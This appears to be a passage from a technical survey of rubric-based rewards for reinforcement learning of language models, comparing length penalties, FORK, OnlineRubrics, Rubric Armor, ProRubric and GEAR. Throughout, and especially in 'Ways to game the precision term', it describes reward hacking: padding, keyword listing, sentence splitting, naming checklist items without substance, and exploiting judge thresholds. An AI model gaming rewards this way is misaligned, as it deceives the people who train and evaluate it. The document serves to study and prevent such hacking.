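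Rewards that punish errors may need a minimum length. When *BalCapRL* (2026) trained an image-captioning model without a length penalty, the captions became shorter than the original model's, possibly because shorter captions risk fewer errors. A minimum of half the reference caption's length prevented this, but a maximum alone did not. BLEU's brevity penalty similarly deters fragments.

*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trained a model to name the emotions a person shows. The reward ignored synonyms, so the model listed many emotion words to increase its chance of a match. To counter this, the paper multiplied the match score by a penalty based on the number of emotion words in the answer and in the reference. This penalty is closer to precision than a character count is, because it counts only the words that could earn credit.

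A length penalty can also lower accuracy when it shortens the model's reasoning instead of its final answer. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained a model on rubrics and tried reducing the reward for reasoning longer than 8,000 tokens, down to zero at 16,000. The reasoning became much shorter, but the model scored 20.9% on CL-bench, the paper's main test. That was below the 24.6% it reached without the penalty, and even below the 22.8% it had scored before reinforcement learning. Reasoning can help a model even if nobody reads it, and OpenAI's adjustment counts only the final answer.

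GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, so when all the answers in a group meet the same criteria, even a tiny length penalty has full effect. The policy then learns to cut text whether or not it is useful. Setting a range of lengths with no penalty avoids this for answers within that range.

*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) uses such a range for agents that work over several turns. A turn of up to 2,000 tokens has no penalty. Beyond that, the penalty rises to about 0.1 at 5,000 tokens and to at most 0.2 for longer turns. It applies only to successful attempts, so shortening a failed attempt doesn't raise its reward. But the penalty is an average over all turns, so an agent could reduce it by adding short turns or splitting a long one, just as a policy can raise its precision by splitting true statements.

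## Adding a precision term to a rubric reward

Ryu and colleagues propose FORK, a reward equal to the F-beta score of rubric recall and precision. Precision here is the share of the answer's sentence-sized units that are both necessary and factually correct.

### How FORK scores an answer

The judge splits the answer into units and decides which criteria the answer meets. For each criterion met, it then lists the units that supply what the criterion asks for. Every criterion has one point of credit, which those units share equally. The credit of unit $i$ is

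$$c_i = \sum_j \frac{m_{ji}}{K_j}$$

where $m_{ji}$ is 1 if unit $i$ contributes to criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $K_j$ is the number of units that contribute to it. Criteria without any contributing units add nothing.

Next, the judge looks at the credits and picks a threshold for this answer. A unit counts as necessary if it has some credit, reaches the threshold and doesn't repeat an earlier necessary unit. The instructions suggest a low threshold for questions that call for a list and a higher one for questions that a few points can answer.

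The judge checks facts separately, using its own knowledge and not a search engine. One wrong claim makes the whole unit incorrect.

Suppose a user asks whether allergies cause coughing and what to take for it. The rubric has four equally weighted criteria: confirm the link, name an antihistamine, warn about drowsiness, and advise seeing a doctor if the cough persists. The following answer meets the first three.

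| Unit | Criteria it helps to meet | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies can cause coughing. | Link | 1.00 |
| Cetirizine, an antihistamine, can help. | Antihistamine | 0.33 |
| Diphenhydramine, another antihistamine, can make you drowsy. | Antihistamine, drowsiness | 1.33 |
| You could try an antihistamine such as cetirizine. | Antihistamine | 0.33 |
| Pollen comes from trees, grasses and weeds. | None | 0.00 |
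| Antibiotics cure allergic coughs. | None | 0.00 |

Recall is 0.75. If the judge sets the threshold at 0.3, four units reach it, but the fourth repeats the second, so precision is 3/6 and F1 is 0.60. At a threshold of 0.5, only the first and third units count, so precision falls to 2/6 and F1 to 0.46.

Ryu and colleagues introduced the credits because judges were poor at deciding directly whether a unit is necessary. They compared candidate judges with the majority verdict of three frontier models on 40 answers. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the judge they chose for training, had a correlation with that verdict of 0.70 on factual correctness but only 0.53 on necessity, compared with 0.76 on choosing the credit threshold. They also deleted units from 40 answers, starting with those the credit method marked as unnecessary. Recall hardly changed until 40% of the units were gone. When they used the judge's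 direct decisions about necessity instead, recall fell gradually as they removed the supposedly unnecessary units.

FORK needs more judge calls than a recall reward. If one call can grade a whole rubric, a recall reward needs one call per answer. FORK needs at least four more, to split the answer into units, match them to criteria, set the threshold and check facts. The medical training run went through 12,519 prompts three times with 16 answers each, or about 600,000 answers, so it needed at least 3 million calls, compared with about 600,000 for a recall reward.

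### What the harmonic mean changes

A simpler design would start with recall and subtract a penalty for low precision. The table compares several rules on a padded answer with precision 0.2 and recall 0.9, and a balanced answer with 0.6 for both.

| Rule | Padded answer | Balanced answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall alone | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Recall − 0.5 × (1 − precision) | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Plain average | 0.55 | 0.60 |
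| F1 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The plain average ranks answers exactly as subtraction with a weight of 1 does. If the subtraction weight is below 0.75, the padded answer scores higher. Even under the plain average, the padded answer could tie by raising its recall to 1. Under F1, perfect recall would raise its score only from 0.327 to 0.333, so high recall cannot make up for very low precision.

If a GRPO group contained only these two answers, the average and F1 would give them the same advantages. In a larger group, other differences between answers can easily outweigh a gap of 0.05, but are less likely to outweigh one of 0.27.

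Equal gains in recall and precision always raise the plain average by the same amount. A small gain in recall raises F-beta by $\beta^2P^2/R^2$ times as much as an equal gain in precision. For the padded answer under F1, this ratio is about one-twentieth.

The plain average failed in the opposite direction in the experiments. Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the RubricHub medical prompts with different ways of combining precision and recall, and GPT-5.4 graded the results. The last column shows the average of the individual answers' F1 scores.

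| Combination used in training | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall alone | 35.7% | 25.5% | 26.4% |
| Plain average | 26.2% | 55.3% | 32.8% |
| F1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 37.5% |
| F1.25 | 35.8% | 49.0% | 38.6% |
| F2 | 35.5% | 43.6% | 36.7% |

When the reward was the plain average of precision and recall, the policy made up for low recall with high precision. The values before training, 46.6% precision and 22.6% recall, help explain this. At those values, a one-point gain in recall raises F1 about four times as much as a one-point gain in precision. The average weights the two equally, so it gives the policy less reason to cover more of the rubric.

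Ryu and colleagues chose beta by trying a few values. At 1.25, recall matched that of the model trained on recall alone, and precision was almost twice as high. Raising beta to 2 lowered precision without improving recall. They leave the search for the best value to later work, and that value may well differ for other rubrics and judges.

*Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (Jhaveri et al., 2025) describes a stricter version of its claim-based F1 reward for clinical notes, in which any note with an F1 below 0.6 earns nothing. With this version, training took fewer passes through the data and ended with similar scores.

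### Results in medicine and science

The next table compares FORK with other rewards on the medical test set. For the win rates, GPT-5.4 compared each model's answers with the untrained model's, without seeing the rubric. Lengths are probably in characters.

| Training reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Length | Win rate on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 | – |
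| Rubric recall | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 | 7.1% |
| Preference over the untrained model's answer | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 | 71.6% |
| F1, necessity judged directly | 33.8% | 47.7% | 44.0% | 4,312 | 63.4% |
| FORK, beta = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 | 74.1% |

FORK's answers were 2.6 times shorter than those of the model trained on recall, but still 45% longer than the untrained model's. With a beta of 1.25, the model met 34.9% of presence criteria, about as many as after recall training, and 42.9% of absence criteria, up from 40.4% before training. None of the rubric changes that Ryu and colleagues tried had raised the share of absence criteria met.

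The preference reward had nearly the same win rate as FORK. This is unsurprising because that reward trains the policy on something very close to what the evaluation measures. FORK's clearer advantage is in recall, which is five points higher.

GPT-5.4 also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained | Rubric recall | FORK, beta = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.83 | 5.34 | 5.73 |
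| Factual correctness | 4.90 | 3.77 | 4.81 |
| Conciseness | 5.58 | 1.14 | 4.49 |
| Relevance | 5.95 | 4.05 | 5.87 |
| Safety | 5.46 | 4.98 | 6.06 |
| Overall quality | 4.94 | 3.29 | 5.20 |

FORK mostly prevented the damage that recall training does to accuracy and relevance. Its gains over the untrained model were in completeness and safety, not accuracy.

In science, where recall training had done less harm, the improvement was smaller. With a beta of 1.25, the win rate was 61.5%, compared with 38.6% after recall training. Precision was 45.1% instead of 33.5%, recall was one point lower, and answers were about a third shorter. In one example, the user asks for the work a force does on a particle moving around a circle. Both models correctly find $2\pi$. The FORK model stops there, but the recall-trained model adds a verification step in which it wrongly calls the force conservative, which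 would make the work zero, and then has to explain away the contradiction.

The medical win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions, and the original ones favor short answers. Ryu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a prompt from *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025). That prompt tells the judge to ignore length and asks about depth and level of detail, among other things. FORK's win rate with a beta of 1 rose to 84.8%, but the version that judges necessity directly reached 84.6%, so the advantage of the credits almost disappeared. Another variant, which measured precision with criteria written before training, rose from 20.7% to 88.6%. The second comparison did not include the recall-trained model, so that model's 3.1% win rate may owe a good deal to the first prompt.

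### Ways to game the precision term

Like other precision scores, FORK's depends on where the policy ends its sentences. "An antihistamine can relieve an allergic cough, and pollen comes from trees, grasses and weeds" is one unit, and it counts in full because it is true and earns credit for the antihistamine. If the policy splits it into two sentences, precision is 0.5, because the sentence about pollen earns no credit.

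Ryu and colleagues tested the effect of unit size, but not whether the policy learns to write longer sentences. In the version that judges necessity directly, they split answers at line breaks instead of between sentences. The larger units gave weaker protection. Answers grew from 4,312 to 5,775 characters and the win rate fell from 44.0% to 37.8%, while recall rose by about two points.

A second problem is that FORK penalizes useful content that the rubric leaves out. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a user asking how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric's only criterion is that the answer mentions that limewater turns milky. One answer mentions this and adds a sentence saying that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which Rezaei and colleagues consider desirable. (Sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a strict judge might reject the sentence anyway.) The added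 sentence doesn't change a recall reward, but FORK gives it no credit, so precision drops from 1 to 0.5 and F1 from 1 to 0.67. An incomplete rubric therefore does more harm when the reward includes a precision term.

The deletion test cannot detect this problem because it measures only the loss of rubric recall. Rubrics from other sources are more informative. On HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians, recall was 13.4% before training, 25.9% after recall training and 25.2% for the FORK model, so FORK lost little of what the physicians wanted. On ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions, the corresponding figures were 48.3%, 64.4% and 58.9%. FORK kept only about two-thirds of the gain there, so some of the missing content was probably useful.

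A reward could also give such content partial credit. Ryu and colleagues describe a reward for video captions, by Gao and colleagues (2026), that gives reduced credit for details that the video supports but the reference list lacks.

The policy can also exploit how the judge classifies text as necessary. In the allergy example, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 raised F1 by 0.14 without changing the text. Since the instructions recommend a low threshold for lists, a policy might gain by presenting an ordinary answer as a list, with one point spread over many items. It can also benefit twice from the same mistake. The judge is instructed to accept the earlier verdicts when it matches units to criteria, so a sentence that wrongly earns a criterion can also count as necessary.

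Ryu and colleagues did not test either of these exploits directly. They checked that FORK keeps its lead over other rubric rewards under both the training judge and GPT-5.4. But both judges are language models, and both receive the same rubric when they measure precision. Whether patients or doctors would agree about which sentences are necessary remains untested.

Counting is less of a problem where the units are unambiguous, like the tool calls in the chemistry experiments by Dariani and colleagues.

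### Writing new criteria during training

Developers can also keep the recall formula and improve the rubric. *CARE* (2026) distinguishes two faults that allow reward hacking. A criterion may contain a loophole, or the rubric may not cover a bad habit that emerges during training. It recommends updating the rubric as hacking appears. *AMARIS* (2026) does this with a stored history of the training run. When a diagnostic report shows hacking, a language model rewrites the exploited criterion and adds penalties, which are stronger if the same exploit has appeared before.

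OnlineRubrics, the method of Rezaei and colleagues, compares the policy's answers with answers from a control model, which is either the untrained model or the policy from the previous step. For each prompt, o3-mini examines eight pairs of answers for differences that the rubric misses and for signs of reward hacking, and turns what it finds into about eight new criteria. All of these have positive weights, including those that an answer meets by avoiding something.

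Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on human-written rubrics and tested on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares its answers to general instructions with those of a reference model. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's bias toward longer answers.

| Training reward | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
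| Same, plus fixed general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| Same, plus OnlineRubrics (control: untrained model) | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| Same, plus OnlineRubrics (control: previous step) | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Training on the human-written rubrics raised the ordinary win rate by 16 points but did not raise the length-controlled win rate. OnlineRubrics raised the ordinary rate by about 25 points and the length-controlled rate by 2 to 3. The new criteria improved the answers, but most of the measured gain still seems to come from length.

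The criteria suggest why, since only 7.69% of samples fell into the group that Rezaei and colleagues label holistic evaluation and anti-gaming. For a question about synthesizing a chemical, the method added 13 criteria. One, worth 3 of the 43 new points, rewards a concise answer. Others reward a purification strategy, an economic analysis, an alternative pathway and advice on scaling up. Comparing two answers shows what one contains and the other lacks, so it is a natural way to find more content to reward. This fits the retest by Ryu and colleagues, in which OnlineRubrics shortened the medical answers by only 5% compared with the original rubric.

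Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. Before training, a language model uses search results to write a permanent set of criteria for each question. At every training step, GPT-4.1 reads the agent's eight answers and proposes more criteria, positive ones for new strengths and negative ones for faults such as reward hacking. The program discards any new criterion on which all the answers score the same and keeps up to five of the rest, choosing those whose scores vary most.

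An agent can raise its citation precision by copying the text it retrieved word for word, and Shao and colleagues give this as an example of a fault that negative criteria can suppress. They demonstrated the method on a different fault, however. They trained Qwen3-8B repeatedly on one request, for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, starting with a single criterion about mentioning the first paper on the subject. Some answers unexpectedly contained Python code. When the criteria could evolve, negative criteria against irrelevant code appeared and such answers became less common. This shows that the method can catch a fault nobody foresaw, but the test covered only one question and a conspicuous fault, so it provides little evidence about padding or copying.

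In the full system, removing the evolving criteria lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points. Reinforcement learning as a whole raised rubric coverage by 11.0 points and answer precision by 7.8, whereas in the medical experiments precision fell as coverage rose. But the training also used search-based criteria and a separate reward for citations, so the gains cannot be attributed to the evolving criteria.

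Like other absence criteria, new criteria against padding also give the policy no training signal once every answer in a group violates them. In DR Tulu, the program would discard such a criterion. Precision still distinguishes an answer with five useless sentences from one with ten.

Ryu and colleagues tried combining the two approaches. In one variant, the judge wrote prohibitions for each answer during training, and precision was the share of units that were correct and complied with them. Precision reached 39.3%, higher than with any recall reward but well below FORK's 53.2%. The win rate was only 14.3%. One possible reason is that each answer had its own prohibitions, so the scores within a group were not strictly comparable.

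### Repairing rubrics before training

*Rubric Armor*, Yang and colleagues' attack-and-repair method, closes loopholes in the rubric before the policy can find them. When the attacking model writes a flawed answer that earns full marks, a separate judge that doesn't see the rubric must confirm that the flaw is real and substantially lowers quality. A revised rubric is kept only if the flawed answer then loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The process ends after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row bring no change.

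The repairs helped more when the attacker wrote out flawed answers than when it only described possible defects. The rubrics' accuracy at picking the better of two answers was 77.1% with written answers, 71.7% with descriptions only, and 70.1% without repairs. On one group of tests, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so the repairs mostly made existing criteria more exact. Short rubrics may themselves discourage padding, since a policy that has met all five criteria gets no more reward for writing more.

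Yang and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 user requests with the repaired rubrics. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 27.7% to 39.6%, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 28.9% to 33.6%. With rubrics from *Chasing the Tail*, the strongest competing method, the win rate was slightly higher at 40.0%, but the length-controlled rate was lower at 31.9%. More of the improvement from repaired rubrics therefore remains after correcting for length, which Yang and colleagues call indirect evidence against reward hacking.

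With the repaired rubrics, the same model also improved on HealthBench Hard, where its score for communication quality rose from 52.7 to 56.3 and its score for completeness rose from 13.6 to 18.4. With the *Chasing the Tail* rubrics, completeness improved less and communication quality fell to 51.2. The experiments did not test copying.

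## Changing how criteria are combined

*Rubric Armor* and OnlineRubrics change what the criteria ask for, and FORK adds a precision term. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, instead attributes the problem to adding up the criteria scores. In a sum, points from one criterion can replace points from any other, so an answer that misses the one decision that matters can make up the lost points by meeting a few easier criteria.

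### A fixed price for every criterion

Under a weighted sum, each criterion met adds its share of the total weight to the reward, regardless of its difficulty or the rest of the answer. Suppose a rubric gives equal weight to deciding whether a patient needs emergency care and to reminding the patient to drink water. The decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model often gets wrong, while the reminder takes one stock sentence. The policy can earn the reward for the reminder much more reliably, and equal weights create no incentive to prioritize the decision. A larger weight on the decision doesn't remove the problem, because meeting enough easy criteria can still make up for getting the decision wrong.

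If the judge gives graded scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, a criterion's weight may not reflect how much meeting it adds to the reward. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge's scores may separate met from unmet by a wide margin for one criterion and a narrow margin for another. Meeting the first then adds more to the reward than meeting the second, even if their weights are equal.

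### Groups that pay only when complete

The paper's remedy, ProRubric, sorts a checklist into two to five groups that follow the phases of a task. For medical triage, these are ruling out dangerous causes, planning tests, and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its weight only if the answer meets all of its criteria:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $W_k$ is the sum of the absolute weights of the criteria in group $k$, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise. For a criterion with negative points, complying means avoiding the fault.

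Let $p_i$ be the policy's chance of complying with criterion $i$, and assume that these chances are independent. A small increase in $p_i$ then raises the expected reward at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell} \prod_{j \in k,\, j \neq i} p_j$$

The benefit of meeting a criterion more often therefore depends on how likely the answer is to meet the rest of its group. Suppose a group worth 30 of 100 points has three equally weighted criteria. The policy tells the user to call an ambulance 40% of the time, explains the danger 80% of the time, and says what to do while waiting 90% of the time. Under a sum, raising any of these rates by 10 percentage points adds 1 point to the expected reward. Under the group rule, it adds 2.16 points for the ambulance advice but only 0.96 for the advice about waiting. If the policy never mentions an ambulance,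 its answers earn nothing for the other two criteria, whereas under a sum they would earn 17 points on average.

Each group also has a failure clause, which names conditions under which the group earns nothing, such as delaying urgent care. An answer can make up for an ordinary deduction by adding more content, but nothing else in the group can restore credit lost to a failure clause. The penalty is broader in *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for training models on images, where an answer that commits a listed pitfall loses the credit for all positive criteria and for the final answer.

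A language model does the grouping once, before training. In one published example, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. ProRubric turns them into four groups: recognizing an emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). Most of the failure conditions in this example are omissions, such as leaving out a CT scan or a closing summary, and none is about unrequested material.

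A high score in one group can still make up for a low score in another, because the groups' rewards are added together. The group with the most criteria also tends to get the most weight. In the example, an answer that fails the emergency group can still earn about three-quarters of the reward.

### The medical experiment

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts with GRPO, using eight answers per prompt, 300 steps and three random seeds per reward. They then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. Coverage is the ordinary score on the criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on and that training did not use, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

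| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
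| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

With the weighted sum, coverage rose by 5.5 points and appropriateness fell by more than half. ProRubric scored higher on both measures, but its appropriateness was still 17 points below the untrained model's. In a repeat of the two runs, appropriateness under the weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps. ProRubric slowed the decline, with appropriateness still at 50.3 by then, but it ended at 35.3.

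One test prompt says only "My baby has a fever." It has two physician criteria. One requires care advice with suitable urgency and an emergency referral that isn't wordy or unclear, and the other requires the answer to ask for missing information or give advice for the likely scenarios. The model trained on the weighted sum failed both in 10,890 characters, while the ProRubric model met both in 5,277, though that is still long for a worried parent.

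The word-for-word grouping is the most direct test of the diagnosis, because it changes how the criteria are combined but keeps their text. It recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, about a third. The holistic score, a single overall rating like the one that worked best for Gunjal and colleagues, did as well as ProRubric.

Changing the weights did not help. The researchers tripled the weights of critical criteria, gave formatting criteria and duplicates zero weight, and penalized needless tests. Appropriateness stayed at about 25, even though the critical criteria would then have made up more than a third of the positive weight if the original weights were equal. Gunjal and colleagues also found little benefit from weights. Their model scored 38.8% on HealthBench without importance labels and 37.2% with them.

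DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the language models used as judges, agreed with physicians' verdicts almost as well as the physicians agreed with one another (0.62 versus 0.65 on an F1 measure). GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from another company, gave much lower scores but also ranked the untrained model first and the weighted sum last. It scored ProRubric below the word-for-word grouping (20.3 versus 22.4), so the benefit of rewriting the criteria and adding failure clauses is less certain than the benefit of grouping.

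### Length as the vehicle

The paper argues that the decline occurs through longer answers but is caused by the sum, which rewards the policy for adding material that is easy to produce. A lower length limit reduces the amount of this material without changing what the reward favors. With the lower limit, answers were 42% shorter, but appropriateness rose by only 1.1 points. ProRubric's answers were longer than these and scored almost 10 points higher. In a separate test with a limit of 2,048 tokens for both models, a judge that saw no rubric preferred ProRubric's medical answers to the weighted-sum model's in 83% of decided comparisons.

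These results show that shortening the answers is not enough, but length may still do harm. The shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. The researchers also trained models with a penalty for drifting from the original model. With a strong penalty, the weighted-sum model wrote 4,100 characters on average and scored 49.3 on appropriateness, but its coverage rose only to 28.4. ProRubric with a weaker penalty averaged 4,900 characters and scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage. In the 4B medical runs, all the reinforcement-trained models that scored above 45 on appropriateness averaged fewer than 5,000 characters.

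### Pricing edits before training

The researchers also checked the incentive without training anything. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts, edited each answer in several ways, and measured how the reward changed. In the table, a full reward is 100 points.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped word for word | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
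| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Paraphrasing changes the score by about 1 point without changing the answer's meaning, so a difference of that size can mean little. Under the weighted sum, removing the key recommendation lowers the score by no more than this. If the effects are additive, removing that recommendation and adding the name of a checklist item would raise the score by about 6 points.

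Grouping removes the reward for naming an item, and ProRubric penalizes a needless test. But removing the key recommendation still lowers all three rewards only slightly, which is a problem for a method meant to protect it. One likely reason is that the untrained model's answers seldom complete a group, and removing another part of a group that already earns nothing doesn't lower the reward.

Anyone with a rubric and a judge can run the same check. It needs a few hundred answers from the starting model and several edited versions of each: some with low-effort additions, some with a harmful addition, some without the essential point, and a paraphrase for comparison. The check should use the judge and combining rule planned for training. A reward is suspect if it rises when an edit makes answers worse, or if it hardly changes when an edit removes the essential point. Scoring 300 answers and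 five edits of each takes 1,800 gradings, compared with about 154,000 in one of these training runs.

The check only covers exploits that someone thinks to try, and the reward each criterion adds changes as the policy learns. It changes most under a group rule, where the reward for meeting one criterion depends on the others.

### Results in four domains

The researchers repeated the training on science, dialogue and writing prompts. To compare domains, they scored 200 answers from each on four general criteria: answering the main request first, fitting the user's situation, avoiding redundancy, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones. The last two columns show how much each of two edits changes the weighted sum.

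| Domain | Untrained score | Change, weighted sum | Change, ProRubric | Naming an item | Adding unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Medicine, where naming an item raises the reward most, had the largest decline. Many science criteria require a derivation, which a policy cannot supply just by mentioning it, and 195 of the 300 naming edits left the science reward unchanged. The policy could still gain reward by adding real content that nobody had requested. Its science answers became more complete and less focused, and the judges disagreed about whether this was better. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answers in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna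 preferred the untrained model's in 90% of the pairs it decided.

Writing is the exception. Adding unrequested substance raised the reward about as much there as in dialogue, but training on the same weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points. The researchers leave the reason open. Of the four domains, the untrained model scored lowest on writing, so extra material may have been more welcome there. Knowing how much an edit changes the reward is therefore not enough to predict whether training will make answers worse.

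Grouping criteria does worse when a reader wants full coverage. On ResearchQA, which tests how much of a scholarly topic an answer covers, ProRubric scored 61.1 and the weighted sum 62.9. But across seven benchmarks from all four domains, ProRubric averaged 46.9 and the weighted sum 45.6.

### Compensation or missing absence criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues had found a similar reversal and linked it to rubrics that leave out important faults. Such omissions cannot fully explain the loss, because the word-for-word grouping added no absence criteria and still recovered a third of it. Compensation cannot fully explain it either, since most of the loss remained under every grouped reward and ProRubric still rewarded added material. On 35 medical answers for which the researchers could match the amount of added text, appending unrequested substantive content raised ProRubric's reward by 48.8 points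 and the weighted sum by 41.4.

Another experiment in the paper compares the two explanations on the same scale. The researchers added one general criterion to every rubric that required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking.

| Combining rule | Appropriateness without the criterion | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |
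| One holistic score | 36.7 | 44.1 |

Under the plain sum, the new criterion helped about as much as word-for-word grouping did. Combining it with ProRubric recovered about 60% of the original loss, so the two remedies seem to address largely separate problems. Coverage did not fall in either case. However, the criterion requires nearly the same thing as the physician criteria used in the test, so the researchers don't count it as part of ProRubric. It also carried as much weight as an average group, which was between a sixth and a third of the new total. That weight may be partly why it helped more than the two general criteria that Ryu and colleagues added to their rubrics.

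A policy can leave out a decisive point and still earn a high reward because points from other criteria compensate for the loss. Padding doesn't lower the reward, even in an answer that gets every important point right, when the rubric has no absence criteria. Both problems probably affected the fever answer. The holistic score is hard to attribute to either one, because a judge that rates a whole answer can mark it down for padding that no criterion mentions.

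The combining rule may matter less when the score isn't used for training. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and compared flat and hierarchical sums with different weights. None of the changes consistently improved the evaluation. The paper did not test groups that give credit only when all their criteria are met, and its answers did not come from a policy trained to exploit the scoring rule.

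### Criteria that depend on one another

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, also reject the plain sum. Their method, GEAR, links individual criteria instead of grouping them, because some credit makes sense only if another condition holds. For example, an answer shouldn't earn much for citing evidence if its facts are wrong, and it shouldn't lose points for omitting a medical disclaimer if it gives no medical advice.

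For each rubric, a language model draws a graph of these dependencies before training. If $p_i$ is the judge's score for criterion $i$, GEAR replaces it with

$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \left(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\right)$$

where the product runs over the criteria $j$ on which criterion $i$ depends. The factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that survives if condition $j$ fails: 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that decides whether the criterion applies at all. Suppose the judge scores an answer 0.9 for its use of evidence and 0.3 for factual accuracy, a strong prerequisite. The evidence score falls to 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.40. The reward is then the usual weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

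Lv and colleagues trained two models with GRPO and tested them on medical, writing and legal tasks. The table gives averages over the three.

| Combining rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating (no credit if a condition fails) | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Weighted sum, with the conditions written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Writing the conditions into the criteria achieved more than half of GEAR's gain without changing the formula, so part of the problem is how the criteria are worded. Hard gating did worse than the plain sum, probably because one mistaken verdict can erase the credit for several correct ones. In human-labeled cases, hard gating kept 23% of the credit that dependent criteria deserved, while GEAR kept 65%.

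In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR's in 72.9% of the pairs that were not ties. They judged how well the answers fit the rubric, not whether experts would consider them correct. GEAR also does little to discourage padding, since a criterion without prerequisites keeps its full weight. The main results are rubric scores. In the ProRubric experiment, scores of this kind rose while appropriateness fell, so the results don't show whether GEAR would prevent that decline.

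Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a simpler gate for questions about images. Their rubrics label each criterion essential or additional, and an answer earns nothing if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Their models averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher over 15 benchmarks than models trained only on the correctness of the final answer. The method also changed several other parts of the reward, so the gate's contribution is unknown.

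### When all the answers earn the same reward

With all-or-nothing credit, every answer sampled for a prompt can get a reward of 0, and GRPO then learns nothing from that prompt. This may have happened when the small search agent was trained with exact match. If an answer has an independent 80% chance of meeting each of eight criteria, it meets all of them 17% of the time, and a batch of eight answers contains no success 23% of the time. With 30 criteria, that 23% rises to 99%.

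This happened in the ProRubric experiments when each checklist was merged into a single group. About two-thirds of the batches then had identical rewards. Appropriateness was 36.9, as high as with several groups, but coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5. Giving each group a score from 0 to 3 instead of a yes-or-no verdict worked about as well as ProRubric, at 36.3 for appropriateness and 35.1 for coverage, so strict all-or-nothing credit is not essential. The better rewards all avoid scoring each criterion separately and then adding up the results.

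All-or-nothing credit can work well when a user gives explicit instructions and wants all of them followed. He et al. compared three rewards on their own test, which gives an answer credit only if it meets every criterion. Training with the all-or-nothing reward led to a score of 58.1, compared with 53.6 for a reward based on the share of criteria met and 55.7 for a mixture of the two. The all-or-nothing reward has an advantage here because it matches the test exactly.

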